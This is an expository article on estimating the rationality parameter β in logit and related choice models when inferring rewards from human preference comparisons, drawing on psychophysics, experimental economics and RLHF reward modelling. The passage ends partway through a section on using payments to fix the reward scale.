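# Estimating how noisy human choices are when inferring rewards from preferences

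## What the rationality parameter is and why choices alone do not reveal it

A person who compares the same two answers on ten different days may prefer the first on seven days and the second on three. Statistical models of choice describe this unreliability with a single number, the rationality parameter, written β. A β of zero means the person chooses at random, and a very large β means they almost always choose the option they value more. β matters when a system infers what people want from their choices, because the choices are its only data and its designers must assume how much of the pattern in them reflects value and how much is noise.

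In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis L. Thurstone observed that people who compare lifted weights or samples of handwriting judge the same pair differently on different occasions. He assumed that the apparent quality of each item fluctuates around a typical value, and he used the size of that fluctuation as the unit of his scale.

### The logit choice rule

Let r(A) and r(B) be the rewards of two options, meaning numbers for how much the person values each. The logit choice rule gives the probability of choosing A over B as

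P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The rule is easier to handle in odds: the odds in favour of A are exp(β(r(A) − r(B))) to 1, so the logarithm of the odds is simply β times the gap in reward. When there are more than two options, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(β r(i)) / Σⱼ exp(β r(j)),

where the sum runs over everything on offer. With β = 1 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the three options get about 67%, 24% and 9% of the choices. For comparisons of two the rule also goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model, and in its general form by that of Boltzmann rationality.

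The temperature is 1/β, and a higher temperature means noisier choices. Suppose someone picks the better of two options 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. Doubling the temperature halves β and therefore halves the logarithm of the odds, so the odds fall to their square root, 3 to 1, or 75%. Doubling it again lowers the probability to about 63%. Halving the original temperature would instead square the odds to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%.

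β also has a unit. If rewards are in dollars, β measures consistency per dollar, and someone with a β of 2 per dollar has a β of 0.02 per cent. The person is the same in both cases; only the reward scale, the size of the unit in which rewards are expressed, has changed. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, plot the rule at two values of what they call precision, which is β under another name. At a payoff difference of 5, a precision of 0.2 gives the better option 73% of the choices, while a precision of 2 gives it all but about one in twenty thousand. Neither value describes a careful or a careless person until one knows what a payoff of 5 is worth.

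### From psychophysics to language models

The exponential form builds on a 1959 proposal by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce that people choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the total stimulus intensity. Goeree and colleagues explain that this ratio fails when payoffs can be negative, and that its predictions change when the same constant is added to every payoff. Replacing each payoff with its exponential fixes both problems and allows a noise parameter.

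Daniel McFadden brought the rule into economics in the 1970s and gave the noise a different meaning. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists regarded the individual's choice as random in itself, while McFadden treated each person as choosing deterministically and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about people and options. In Access Magazine, McFadden recalled drawing on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce, and described a population whose tastes vary, so that a change in cost alters some people's choices but not others'. The same formula can therefore describe either one person who chooses inconsistently or a population of consistent people who differ from each other.

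In the 2000s, researchers adopted the logit rule for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from watching someone act. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list methods by Ramachandran and Amir (2007) and by Ziebart and colleagues (2008) among those that assume the rule. In these methods, the options are actions or whole courses of action. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the idea to behaviour that hardly looks like choosing. On their account, a person who switches off a robot has chosen that outcome over letting the robot carry on, so the logit rule can be used to infer something about reward from that choice.

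*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from comparisons to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. The current name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came later and spread with the training of language models.

In its standard form RLHF has three stages, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in statistical terms. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. They then pay annotators to compare pairs of the model's answers, and fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, so that the answers people chose tend to score higher. Finally they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Because the reward model is imperfect,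 a policy (the system's way of responding) that pursued the score alone could drift into odd answers that happen to score well. Training therefore charges a cost for leaving the reference policy, the system's behaviour before this last stage. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and τ sets the price. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. That looks much like the logit rule, and several papers accordingly write β for the penalty or its inverse. But τ is a setting that developers choose for the machine, while β describes the people who made the comparisons.

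Liu and colleagues omit β from the comparison rule, which amounts to setting it to 1. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) say in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that practitioners typically fix β at one value for every annotator and every comparison.

### The most random behaviour that reaches a given reward

Jeon and colleagues justify why errors should follow this curve by starting from how little the modeller knows. Suppose a person chooses among n options with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and the modeller knows only that the person's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many sets of probabilities fit that description. The principle of maximum entropy is to pick the most random of them, since any other would assume a regularity for which there is no evidence. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures this randomness. It is zero when one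 option is certain and largest when all are equally likely.

The problem is then to maximise H subject to two constraints, that the probabilities sum to one and that Σ pᵢrᵢ equals the best reward minus ε. Attach a multiplier μ to the first constraint and β to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero:

−ln pᵢ − 1 + βrᵢ − μ = 0.

Solving for pᵢ gives a constant times exp(βrᵢ), and dividing by the sum to satisfy the first constraint gives the logit rule. This solution is unique because entropy is concave. The rationality parameter β is the multiplier on average reward, and the size of the shortfall determines its value. β is infinite when a person has no shortfall and zero when they do no better than choosing at random.

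To illustrate the principle, suppose a person chooses among three options worth 0, 1 and 2 and averages 1.5. They could reach that average by splitting their choices evenly between the top two options, which has an entropy of 0.69, or by taking the best option three times in four and the worst otherwise, which has an entropy of 0.56. The logit rule with β = 0.83 reaches the same average with probabilities of about 12%, 27% and 62%. Its entropy is 0.90, the highest possible for that average.

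The entropy argument justifies an assumption for modellers who know only the average reward, but it is not evidence that people's errors are as random as they could be. With a single pair of options, the average reward already fixes the one free probability, so maximizing entropy adds nothing. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, finds a similar gap in the derivation that goes back to Luce, which assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. That assumption forces the exponential form only when there are at least three options, and RLHF mostly uses two. Constraining the average reward over a whole collection of pairs repairs the entropy argument and yields the logit rule with one β for all of them. The substantive claim is then that the same β fits both close and lopsided pairs, which rival error models contradict.

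### Only the product of β and reward shows up in choices

Grant that the rule is right. It is still impossible to read β off a record of choices, however long.

Suppose a person has made n comparisons, choosing wᵢ and rejecting lᵢ in the i-th. The likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the choices the person actually made, is the product over all n comparisons of

1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(wᵢ) − r(lᵢ)))).

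Multiplying every reward by a positive number c and dividing β by c leaves the likelihood unchanged, because the expression inside each exponential becomes (β/c)(c·r(wᵢ) − c·r(lᵢ)), which equals β(r(wᵢ) − r(lᵢ)). For example, doubling the rewards and halving β changes no prediction. Since this holds for any c and any set of comparisons, more data cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards. The same proof also works for choices among many options, where β and r again appear only as a product.

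A 90% preference could equally come from a reward gap of 2.2 with a β of 1, a gap of 1.1 with a β of 2, or a gap of 22 with a β of 0.1. Pitis concludes that a claim about the right temperature is meaningless until someone fixes the reward scale. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where the players' behaviour depends only on the ratio of value to temperature.

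A convention that fixes the scale of the reward can remove the ambiguity within the model. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of several components, with weights that must add up to one. Given sufficiently varied comparisons, the weights and the temperature then each have a single best value. But a different convention would give a different temperature for the same choices. To measure how noisy a person's choices are in units that mean something outside the model, an investigator needs independent knowledge of what the options are worth, such as the amount of money each one pays.

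If one β covers everybody and the reward model can take any scale, the habit of setting β to 1 is only a choice of unit and cannot be wrong. It becomes a factual claim once something else fixes the scale. Suppose two annotators value a pair of answers identically, but one picks the better answer 90% of the time and the other 75%. The first then has twice the β of the second in any unit, so giving both a β of 1 is an error. The unit also matters when the learned reward is combined with the KL penalty. Doubling the reward has the same effect on the trained policy as halving τ, so a developer who reuses τ with a reward model on a different scale unintentionally changes the strength of the training.

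### What errors reveal about size

A chooser who never errs is a rather poor source of information about how much people value things, because their choices reveal only the order of the rewards. If such a person always takes A over B and B over C, the rewards could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1. Jeon and colleagues make the same observation about the choice rule itself, noting that as β grows without limit, each choice implies only that the chosen option is worth at least as much as the others.

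Errors add information about the relative sizes of the reward gaps between options. Suppose a person takes A over B 75% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. The logarithms of the odds are 1.1 and 2.2, so the reward gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. This ratio can be calculated without knowing β, because β cancels. Adding the two logarithms also gives a testable prediction that the person will take A over C about 96% of the time, or at odds of 27 to 1.

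Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. With a known β and unlimited comparisons of stretches of behaviour, logit noise determines the reward of everything that can happen, whereas noiseless comparisons leave at least the scale undetermined and sometimes reveal little more than the ordering. They add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of error would not provide the same information. Thurstone had already identified one way it can fail. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, a companion paper, he imagined three specimens, A, B and C, each harder to judge consistently than the one before. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, yet the second distance is 50% larger than the first, because judgments of B and C vary more than judgments of A and B.

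Noise helps only up to a point. At a β of zero, the person picks each option half the time, so the choices carry no information about the reward. For a given gap and a known β, the logit formula implies that a fixed number of comparisons measures the gap most precisely when the person gets the pair right about 92% of the time. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found a benefit of moderate noise in simulation. The study generated 20 small decision problems, each with 64 candidate reward functions, and had a program infer the true one from the actions of simulated people. After 30 observed steps, a Boltzmann-rational chooser with a β of 10 had revealed more about its reward than a perfect one. The program was given both the form of the noise and the value of β, neither of which is known for real people.

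### Four things that look like noise

Real choices depart from a common ranking for several reasons, and the logit rule describes only one of them. If 100 annotators each compare A and B once and 75 choose A, any of the following would explain the result.

| Source | How 75 of 100 choose A | If the same person sees the pair again | If the better option becomes far better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency within a person | Everyone picks A with probability 0.75 | The answer often changes | Errors all but disappear |
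| Random slips | Everyone prefers A, but answers at random half the time | The answer sometimes changes | A quarter of answers stay wrong |
| Systematic bias | B is better, but A is longer and most people favour length | A usually wins again | A keeps winning until the gap outgrows the bias |
| Disagreement | 75 people prefer A and 25 prefer B, all firmly | Everyone repeats their answer | No common gap exists |

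A logit model fitted to the pooled answers estimates the same product of β and the reward gap in all four cases, 1.1 in favour of A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of each comparison as the reward gap times the person's attention, plus a default leaning towards one side. It proves that if attention and the default can vary from pair to pair, any rewards can fit the data perfectly, because the defaults can make up any difference. A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind would not remove this ambiguity.

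Slips are "simple mistakes due to limited time, attention, or care", a phrase Horter and colleagues quote from an earlier list of problems with RLHF. Economists call such a mistake a tremble, and its probability is the slip rate. Unlike logit errors, slips do not become rarer as the difference in reward between the options grows, so a few wrong answers on very easy pairs can lower an estimate of β that doesn't account for slips.

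Bias does more harm because it does not average out. Horter and colleagues built training data in which the label favoured a response showing a known cognitive bias three times out of four. A logit model fit to these labels gives the biased response the higher reward at every positive β, so changing β for the whole dataset changes the size of the error but not its direction. They therefore lower β only for comparisons where a language model flags possible bias in the chosen response, so that these comparisons count for less. In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could give a worse estimate of the reward than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the initial guess.

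Disagreement between annotators is easiest to mistake for noise when each annotator sees each pair only once. Thurstone's Case I concerns one observer who judges the same pairs many times, and his Case II concerns a group whose members judge each pair once. Moving from the first to the second takes an extra assumption, which he thought safe for practical purposes unless the group is "split in some curious way", as annotators with different tastes are. In experimental economics, *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) models differences in preference and noise in decisions as separate quantities, and uses experiments that record both choices and stated valuations from the same subjects. In the last row of the table, all 100 people are perfectly consistent, but the pooled β makes them look unreliable.

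## Choosing a model of the errors

The logit rule is one of several ways to turn a difference in value into a rate of mistakes, and β means something different in each. Economists have compared these error models most thoroughly on choices between gambles, where people often contradict themselves. *Stochastically more risk averse* (Wilcox, 2008) cites several experiments in which people changed their answer to the same pair of gambles within minutes, although nothing relevant had changed. The error model affects how we interpret such data. *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories* (Loomes and Sugden, 1995) shows that the same theory of what people value can yield very different predictions when combined with different error models.

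Take a choice between $40 for sure and a gamble with an even chance of $10 or $100. The gamble pays $55 on average, but a cautious person may still prefer the $40. Economists describe this caution with a utility function u, which gives the value of each sum of money, and they take the reward of a gamble to be the average utility of its outcomes. A common choice is constant relative risk aversion,

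u(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), with u(x) = ln x when ρ = 1,

where ρ measures risk aversion. At ρ = 0 only the average payment matters, and higher values mean more caution. "Constant" means that multiplying every sum by the same factor never changes which option the person prefers.

### Where the noise enters

In the most common models, each option's reward receives a random term and the person picks the option with the higher total. If the random terms follow an extreme value distribution, the logit rule results. If they follow a normal distribution, the result is the probit rule,

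P(A over B) = Φ(β(r(A) − r(B))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The two are hard to tell apart on close pairs. Suppose each is scaled so that the better option wins 75% of the time at some gap in reward. At twice that gap, logit gives 90% and probit 91%. At six times the gap, logit still allows one error in 730 choices, while probit allows about one in 38,000, so a few mistakes on very easy pairs count much more heavily against probit. The scaling also shows that the two values of β are not interchangeable, since a logit β of 1 corresponds to a probit β of roughly 0.6. An experiment on judging line lengths, described in the next section, tests which distribution the errors follow.

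Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, used a simpler model in which the person has a fixed preference and gets it wrong equally often on every pair. With a slip rate of s, the error rate is s/2, because half of the random answers are right by luck. Slips can also be added to the logit rule. If L is the logit probability of choosing A, then

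P(A over B) = (1 − s) L + s/2.

Some papers report the probability that an answer is reversed, while others report the slip rate, the probability that it is chosen at random. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates teachers who choose by a logit rule, then reverses their answers with a small probability. Reversing 5% of answers is equivalent to a slip rate of 10%, because a random choice between two options matches the original answer half the time.

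Loomes and Sugden proposed that the taste itself varies. In this random preference model, as Wilcox describes it, a person has an urn full of tastes, draws one for each choice, applies it without error and puts it back. If risk aversion is the only taste that varies, and its fluctuations follow a logistic distribution, Apesteguia and Ballester (2014), in *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion*, give a formula that amounts to

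P(safe option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ρ − ρ*))).

Here ρ is the person's typical risk aversion, and ρ* is the level at which the two options are equally good, about 0.64 for the $40 pair. In this model β measures how tightly the tastes cluster, in units of risk aversion.

Wilcox's own proposal, contextual utility, keeps the noise on value but scales it to the pair:

P(A over B) = F(β(r(A) − r(B)) / (u(best) − u(worst))),

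where F is the logistic or normal curve, and best and worst are the highest and lowest sums that either option could pay. The idea comes from experiments on perception. Listeners confuse the same target tones more often when the tones they hear during the session span a wider range.

The models differ most in what they predict at the extremes.

| Model | Options nearly equal in value | Options far apart in value | One option worse in every respect |
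|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Close to 50% | Errors fall towards zero | Many errors if the gap in value is small |
| Probit | Close to 50% | Errors fall towards zero faster | Many errors if the gap in value is small |
| Slips only | Same error rate as any other pair | Same error rate as any other pair | Same error rate as any other pair |
| Random preferences | Close to 50% if typical taste is near break-even | Few errors if nearly all tastes agree | No errors |
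| Contextual utility | Close to 50% | Errors fall, but to a floor set by β | Left out of the formula; Wilcox uses a slip rate |

The clearest evidence comes from the last column. Someone with ρ = 1 and a logit β of 10 takes the $40 over the gamble 91% of the time. Suppose the same person chooses between that gamble, which pays $10 or $100, and another that pays $9 or $99 on the same coin flip. The second gamble pays $1 less however the coin lands, but the gap in average utility is only 0.058, so the logit rule predicts that the person will choose it 36% of the time.

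People rarely choose an option that is plainly worse than the alternative. Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, gave participants each decision problem twice and compared three error models. The model that adds noise to value predicted more choices of plainly worse options than occurred. The random-preference model predicted none, so it could not explain the few that did occur. The model with only a constant error rate generally performed poorly.

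Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, argue that people have both varying tastes and noisy responses, and that leaving one out distorts the estimate of the other. They simulate a person choosing between $5 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The person's taste for risk varies so that the $5 is the better option 60% of the time, and logit noise with a β of 1 is added to the choice. The person still takes the gamble 53% of the time, because the utility gap can be large when the gamble is better, so noise seldom reverses the preference, but is small when the $5 is better, so noise often does. When Bhatia and Loomes fitted a model with only logit noise to simulated choices of this kind, risk-neutral people appeared risk-averse, and highly risk-averse people appeared less risk-averse than they were.

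### The 10% assumption in early deep reinforcement learning

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) combined the logit rule with a slip rate. Their annotators, mostly contractors, compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games, and took three to five seconds per answer on average. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, so the predicted probability was 0.9L + 0.05, where L is the probability under the logit rule. They reasoned that people make some errors at a constant rate, however large the difference in reward.

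Assuming that annotators sometimes answer at random protects the fit against wrong answers on obvious pairs. Suppose the product of β and the reward gap is 10 and the annotator presses the wrong key. The logit rule gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Training penalises a reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each answer, which here is 10, and the easiest way to reduce this penalty is to shrink the gap. If the model assumes that 10% of answers are random, the probability cannot fall below 5%, so the penalty cannot exceed 3. Shrinking a gap of this size slightly then lowers the penalty by less than a thousandth as much as under the logit rule, so the wrong answer has far less effect on the estimate.

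Leaving out a slip rate biases the estimated rewards. If 5% of answers are wrong on every obvious pair, a plain logit model fitted to those pairs puts the product of β and the reward gap at about 2.9 for each. The model would then place a robot that stumbles and one that never gets up equally far below a robot that runs.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their modifications to the basic method had helped in early experiments, but none of the six variations they later tested changed the slip rate. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they did not explain how they chose 10%, and instead estimates the rate from the data. If the rate is fixed in advance and set too high, the model may be unable to fit people's choices. At a 10% slip rate, no option can win more than 95% of the time, so if people pick the better clip 99% of the time on some pair, no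 gap in reward can reproduce their answers. Training will then keep widening the gap until something else, such as a penalty on large parameters, stops it.

### How a cautious person can look bold

The $40 pair shows another defect of adding noise to value. It appears when we compare two people who both follow the logit rule with β = 1, one with a risk aversion of 1 and the other with a risk aversion of 2.

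The first person's utility is the logarithm of the amount of money, x. The $40 has a utility of 3.689 and the gamble has an expected utility of (2.303 + 4.605)/2 = 3.454. With a difference of 0.235, this person takes the safe option 56% of the time. The second person's utility is −1/x, so the $40 has a utility of −0.025 and the gamble has an expected utility of −(0.1 + 0.01)/2 = −0.055. The difference is only 0.03, so the second person takes the safe option just 51% of the time, and therefore gambles more often than the first despite being more cautious.

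With β held at 1, the predicted share of safe choices peaks at just over 56%, when risk aversion is about 0.9, and then falls back towards 50%. This causes two problems for estimating risk aversion from choices. Someone who always took the $40 would get an estimate of 0.9, however cautious they were, and someone who took it 53% of the time could have a risk aversion of either 0.7 or 1.4.

Apesteguia and Ballester proved that this failing is general. If two people's values follow expected utility, one person is more risk-averse than the other, and the model adds continuous noise of the usual kind with the same β for both, there is always a pair of options for which it predicts that the more risk-averse person takes the riskier option more often. They also showed that, under either constant relative or constant absolute risk aversion, the predicted share of risky choices eventually rises with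 risk aversion whenever the choice is between a gamble and a sure sum that lies between the gamble's best and worst outcomes.

This happens because the unit of reward changes with ρ. The gap of 0.235 at ρ = 1 is in logarithms of dollars, while the gap of 0.03 at ρ = 2 is in reciprocals of dollars. Setting β to 1 for both people therefore makes an unintended assumption about their relative consistency.

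One remedy is to fit a separate β for each person. Wilcox tried this on data from an experiment by the economist John Hey, in which 53 people each made 500 choices between gambles. The fitted β rose steeply with risk aversion, by a factor of about 70 for each unit of ρ. That was just enough to order the participants correctly on gambles with prizes of up to £150. But if the same relationship held for prizes of £100, £150 and £200, the most cautious people would again look bold.

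Contextual utility removes the unit by dividing the difference in utility between the two options by the range of utility from $10 to $100. For the first person, whose utility is logarithmic, this gives 0.235 / 2.303 = 0.10. For the second, it gives 0.03 / 0.09 = 0.33. With β = 1, the first person now chooses the safe option 53% of the time and the second 58%, which is the right order because the second is more risk-averse. This works because the result of the division equals the position of $40 between $10 and $100 on the person's own utility scale, minus one half. That position is 0.60 for the first person and 0.83 for the second, and by a theorem John Pratt published in 1964, it rises with risk aversion. It cannot exceed 1, so with β = 1 even an extremely cautious person takes the $40 only 62% of the time.

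Random preferences restore the order in a different way, by putting the noise in risk aversion itself. If the same fluctuation affects two people, the more cautious one never gambles when the less cautious one plays safe, so the share of safe choices can only rise with risk aversion, ρ. With β = 1 in this model's units, that share is 59% at ρ = 1 and 80% at ρ = 2, and it approaches 100% as ρ increases further.

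The contextual repair can fail when a pair of options involves more than three possible sums of money, a case Wilcox's guarantee does not cover. Apesteguia and Ballester compare $15 for sure with a gamble that can pay $0, $5, $10, $15 or $20. As risk aversion rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the scaled gap in favour of the $15 falls from 0.21 to 0.13, so the model again predicts that a more risk-averse person is less likely to choose the sure $15.

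### Was the demand too strict?

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, replied that the critics' requirement was too strong. Wilcox required the share of safe choices to rise with risk aversion whenever one gamble is a more spread-out version of another with the same average, and Apesteguia and Ballester required this for a still wider class of pairs. Keffert and Schweizer give the example of adding a little risk to only the best outcomes of a gamble. A moderately cautious person dislikes the change. An extremely cautious person hardly cares, because they consider almost nothing but the worst outcome, which is the same in both versions. The preference for the safer version is therefore strongest at some middle level of caution, so a model whose choice probabilities follow the strength of preference can reasonably predict fewer safe choices when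 caution is extreme.

Keffert and Schweizer measure the strength of a preference in money, as the amount that must be added to the worse option to make it as good as the better one. Their weaker requirement is that safe choices should become more common as risk aversion rises only for pairs where this premium also rises. The premium always rises with risk aversion when one option is a guaranteed sum. In the $40 example, the gamble needs an extra $5.21 at a risk aversion of 1 and $14.24 at 2, so the ordinary logit model still fails the weaker requirement. Keffert and Schweizer say they share the concerns about adding noise to expected utility.

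Their own model adds the noise to the premium. With a β of 0.1 per dollar, people choose the safe option 63% of the time at a risk aversion of 1 and 81% of the time at 2. This version has an advantage for estimating β, because the noise is measured in dollars whatever a person's risk aversion.

The problem is worst when everyone shares one β, as is usual in reward learning. Keffert and Schweizer used data from an earlier experiment to estimate each participant's risk aversion with the standard model, which adds noise to expected utility. Making all participants share one noise level compressed the estimates into a narrow range. When each participant had their own noise level, the estimates mostly agreed with those from models that avoid the problem.

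### When options are hard to compare

Logit and probit predict the same error rate for any two pairs with the same gap in reward. In a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo, the error rate also depended on how similar the options were. They asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas but different shapes. People picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle of similar shape and 67% of the time against the one of different shape, and they chose equally often between the two smaller ones. Under the logit rule, that equal split means the smaller rectangles have the same value, so the 85% and 67% should have been equal.

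He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, study a family of models that allows for this. The formula, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, is

P(A over B) = F((r(A) − r(B)) / d(A, B)),

where d measures how different the two options are and F rises from 0 to 1, with F(0) = 1/2. The measure must behave like a distance, so that going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly. A β inside F would only rescale d, so in effect each pair has its own β, equal to 1/d. If F is the logistic curve, the rectangles of different shape are about 2.4 times as far apart as those of similar shape.

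People can more easily see a tiny difference in value when the options are similar. In an old example, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle leaves the child still undecided, but the child would immediately choose the bicycle with the bell over the same bicycle without one. A logit model cannot produce this pattern. If the child chooses the plain bicycle and the pony equally often, the model gives them equal value, so any improvement that makes the child almost certain to choose the new bicycle over the old one must also make the child almost certain to choose it over the pony.

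He and Natenzon prove that the formula can describe a set of choices between pairs exactly when those choices satisfy a condition called moderate transitivity. If a person takes A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, they must take A over C more than 60% of the time. Logit and probit require more than 80%. In an experiment at Caltech, the experimenters tuned two money gambles for each of 21 students, one riskier than the other, until the student chose them about equally often. A third gamble, plainly better than the less risky one, was chosen over it 95% of the time but over the riskier one only 78% of the time. These results violate the logit and probit condition but satisfy moderate transitivity.

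Wilcox shows that contextual utility also satisfies moderate transitivity on ordinary gambles, because the range of utilities in a pair acts as a distance. The family of models from He and Natenzon is much broader, which makes it harder to use for inferring rewards. If an investigator can choose d freely for each pair, every pair has its own ambiguity between β and the reward gap. Requiring d to be a distance rules out some combinations, but separating r from d in practice requires an outside measure of similarity, such as the difference in the rectangles' shapes.

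### What should decide the choice

Fit to existing data is a weak guide for choosing a model. Wilcox compared the models on choices by 80 people in an experiment by Hey and Chris Orme. Contextual utility fitted best, but its lead over logit and random preferences was not statistically convincing. Wilcox then fitted the models to gambles with prizes of £0, £10 and £20 or £0, £10 and £30, and used them to predict the same people's choices among gambles with prizes of £10, £20 and £30. This was a hard test because people chose the safer gamble 76% of the time in the first two sets but only 38% of the time in the third.

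Contextual utility predicted choices over these new prizes significantly better than every alternative. Excluding one variant that did badly throughout, changing the error model improved the log-likelihood of the predictions by up to 113, while changing the theory of how people value gambles improved it by at most 21. The theory of value had mattered more on the data used for fitting. Anyone who wants an estimate of β to hold beyond the original choices should therefore test the error model on options unlike those used to fit it.

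Contextual utility performed best in that test, but it doesn't carry over to comparisons of two videos or two written answers. If neither option involves chance, the best and worst outcomes in the pair are the options themselves, so the gap in value equals the range and the model predicts the same error rate for every pair. Random preferences carry over more easily. An annotator might weigh accuracy against brevity differently from one comparison to the next. In that case, they should reject an answer that is both more accurate and shorter only by mistake.

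For such comparisons, a logit rule with a fitted slip rate is a reasonable starting point, because it adds only one parameter and covers the failure most likely to distort large gaps. Pairs with an obvious answer can show whether the slip rate is needed, which it is if errors level off above zero. Researchers can also compare pairs that have the same known gap but differ in similarity, to check whether one β fits them all. If people err much more often on the dissimilar pairs, as they did with the rectangles, a single β will make differences in difficulty look like differences in reward.

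## Collecting choices that pin the noise down

Choices alone fix only the product of β and the reward, so estimating β itself requires outside information. One source is a calibration task in which the investigator sets the value of every option. Where that is impossible, the investigator can attach a payment to each option and use money as the unit of reward. Comparing people who want the same thing, repeating questions and timing the answers also help, but they don't fix the unit of reward.

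### Tasks with known values

A calibration task needs options whose values the investigator knows exactly but the participant can judge only roughly. A choice between $5 and $6 would be useless, since hardly anyone gets it wrong. Psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical objects, is a good source of such tasks because experimenters can precisely measure the things participants perceive imperfectly, as Brañas-Garza and Smith explain in *Imperfect Perception and Stochastic Choice in Experiments* (2023).

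Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths* (published in the *Journal of Economic Psychology* in 2025), paid 119 people according to the length of the lines they picked. At the higher of two payment rates, earnings rose by 10 cents per pixel, from nothing for a 120-pixel line (5.6 cm) to $20 for a 320-pixel line (14.9 cm). The lower rate paid half as much. Every participant judged the same 60 pairs at each rate, in alternating blocks of 20, and at the end received the earnings from one randomly drawn choice at each rate.

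Participants could see only one line at a time. Clicking on one half of the screen showed the line there and hid the other, and participants could switch between them for as long as they liked. The program randomly put the longer line on the left or right. Duffy and Smith count 12 sizes of difference, although their list of pairs contains 16, from 1 pixel (about half a millimetre) to 40 pixels. With 238 judgments of each pair, the researchers could trace how accuracy rises with the difference.

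| Difference in pixels | Longer line 160 pixels | Longer line 240 pixels | Longer line 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% correct | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 76.1% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| 10 | 89.5% | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| 20 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| 40 | 100% | 99.6% | 97.1% |

Because the differences are known, β can be calculated by dividing the log odds of a correct choice by the difference. For pairs 10 pixels apart, β is 0.21 per pixel when the longer line is 160 pixels and 0.13 when it is 320, so a single β per pixel does not fit all the lines, even though every pixel paid the same. Relative differences predict accuracy better, since people were right 95.8% of the time both when choosing between 160 and 145 pixels and when choosing between 320 and 290. Consistent with this, models based on the logarithm of length fitted better than models based on length itself. The noise seems to come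 more from visual perception than from weighing money, and doubling the payment did not significantly change accuracy. A calibration task measures β for that task, and using the value elsewhere requires a further assumption.

Duffy and Smith also found that logit, which corresponds to errors with a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, fitted the experiment's choices better than probit in 17 of 18 model versions. The versions varied how perceived length depends on true length and which parameters differ between people. They measured fit by the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. In the simplest version, logit scored 14,169 and probit 14,221.

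To check that this method can tell the two distributions apart, they simulated the experiment 800 times with errors from a known distribution, and the method picked the right one in 92% to 97% of the runs under each setting. But the simulated people were all identical. When the models for the real data gave each person their own β and leaning towards the left or right line, logit's lead shrank to 6 points or fewer, and in one version probit led by one point. Pooling people whose errors are normal but differ in spread also produces more large errors than a single normal distribution would. The evidence for the Gumbel distribution is therefore strong for pooled choices but weaker for any one person.

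Participants' bias toward one side mattered far more than the shape of the errors. Fitting a separate side bias for each participant improved the score by over 1,000 points. Placing the lines randomly keeps this bias from favouring the longer one, but the bias still causes mistakes, and a model without a term for it will treat those mistakes as noise and underestimate β.

Lines also avoid the similarity problem raised by the rectangles and gambles in the previous section, because they differ only in length. Of 56 sets of three lines, 54 met the transitivity condition that logit and probit require. In 100 simulated experiments with logit choosers, 54 was also the most common result, so two failures are about what chance would produce.

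### A payment as the yardstick

Most things people choose between have no known value. But if each option comes with a payment, the payments have one. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, use this in the design of an auction, for example one in which a grid operator pays households to move their electricity use to other hours. Each household has a private cost c for every schedule and answers questions about which of two schedules it prefers. If schedule a comes with a payment p(a), its reward is p(a) − c(a), and the logit rule gives

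log-odds of a over b = β(p(a) − p(b)) − β(c(a) − c(b)).

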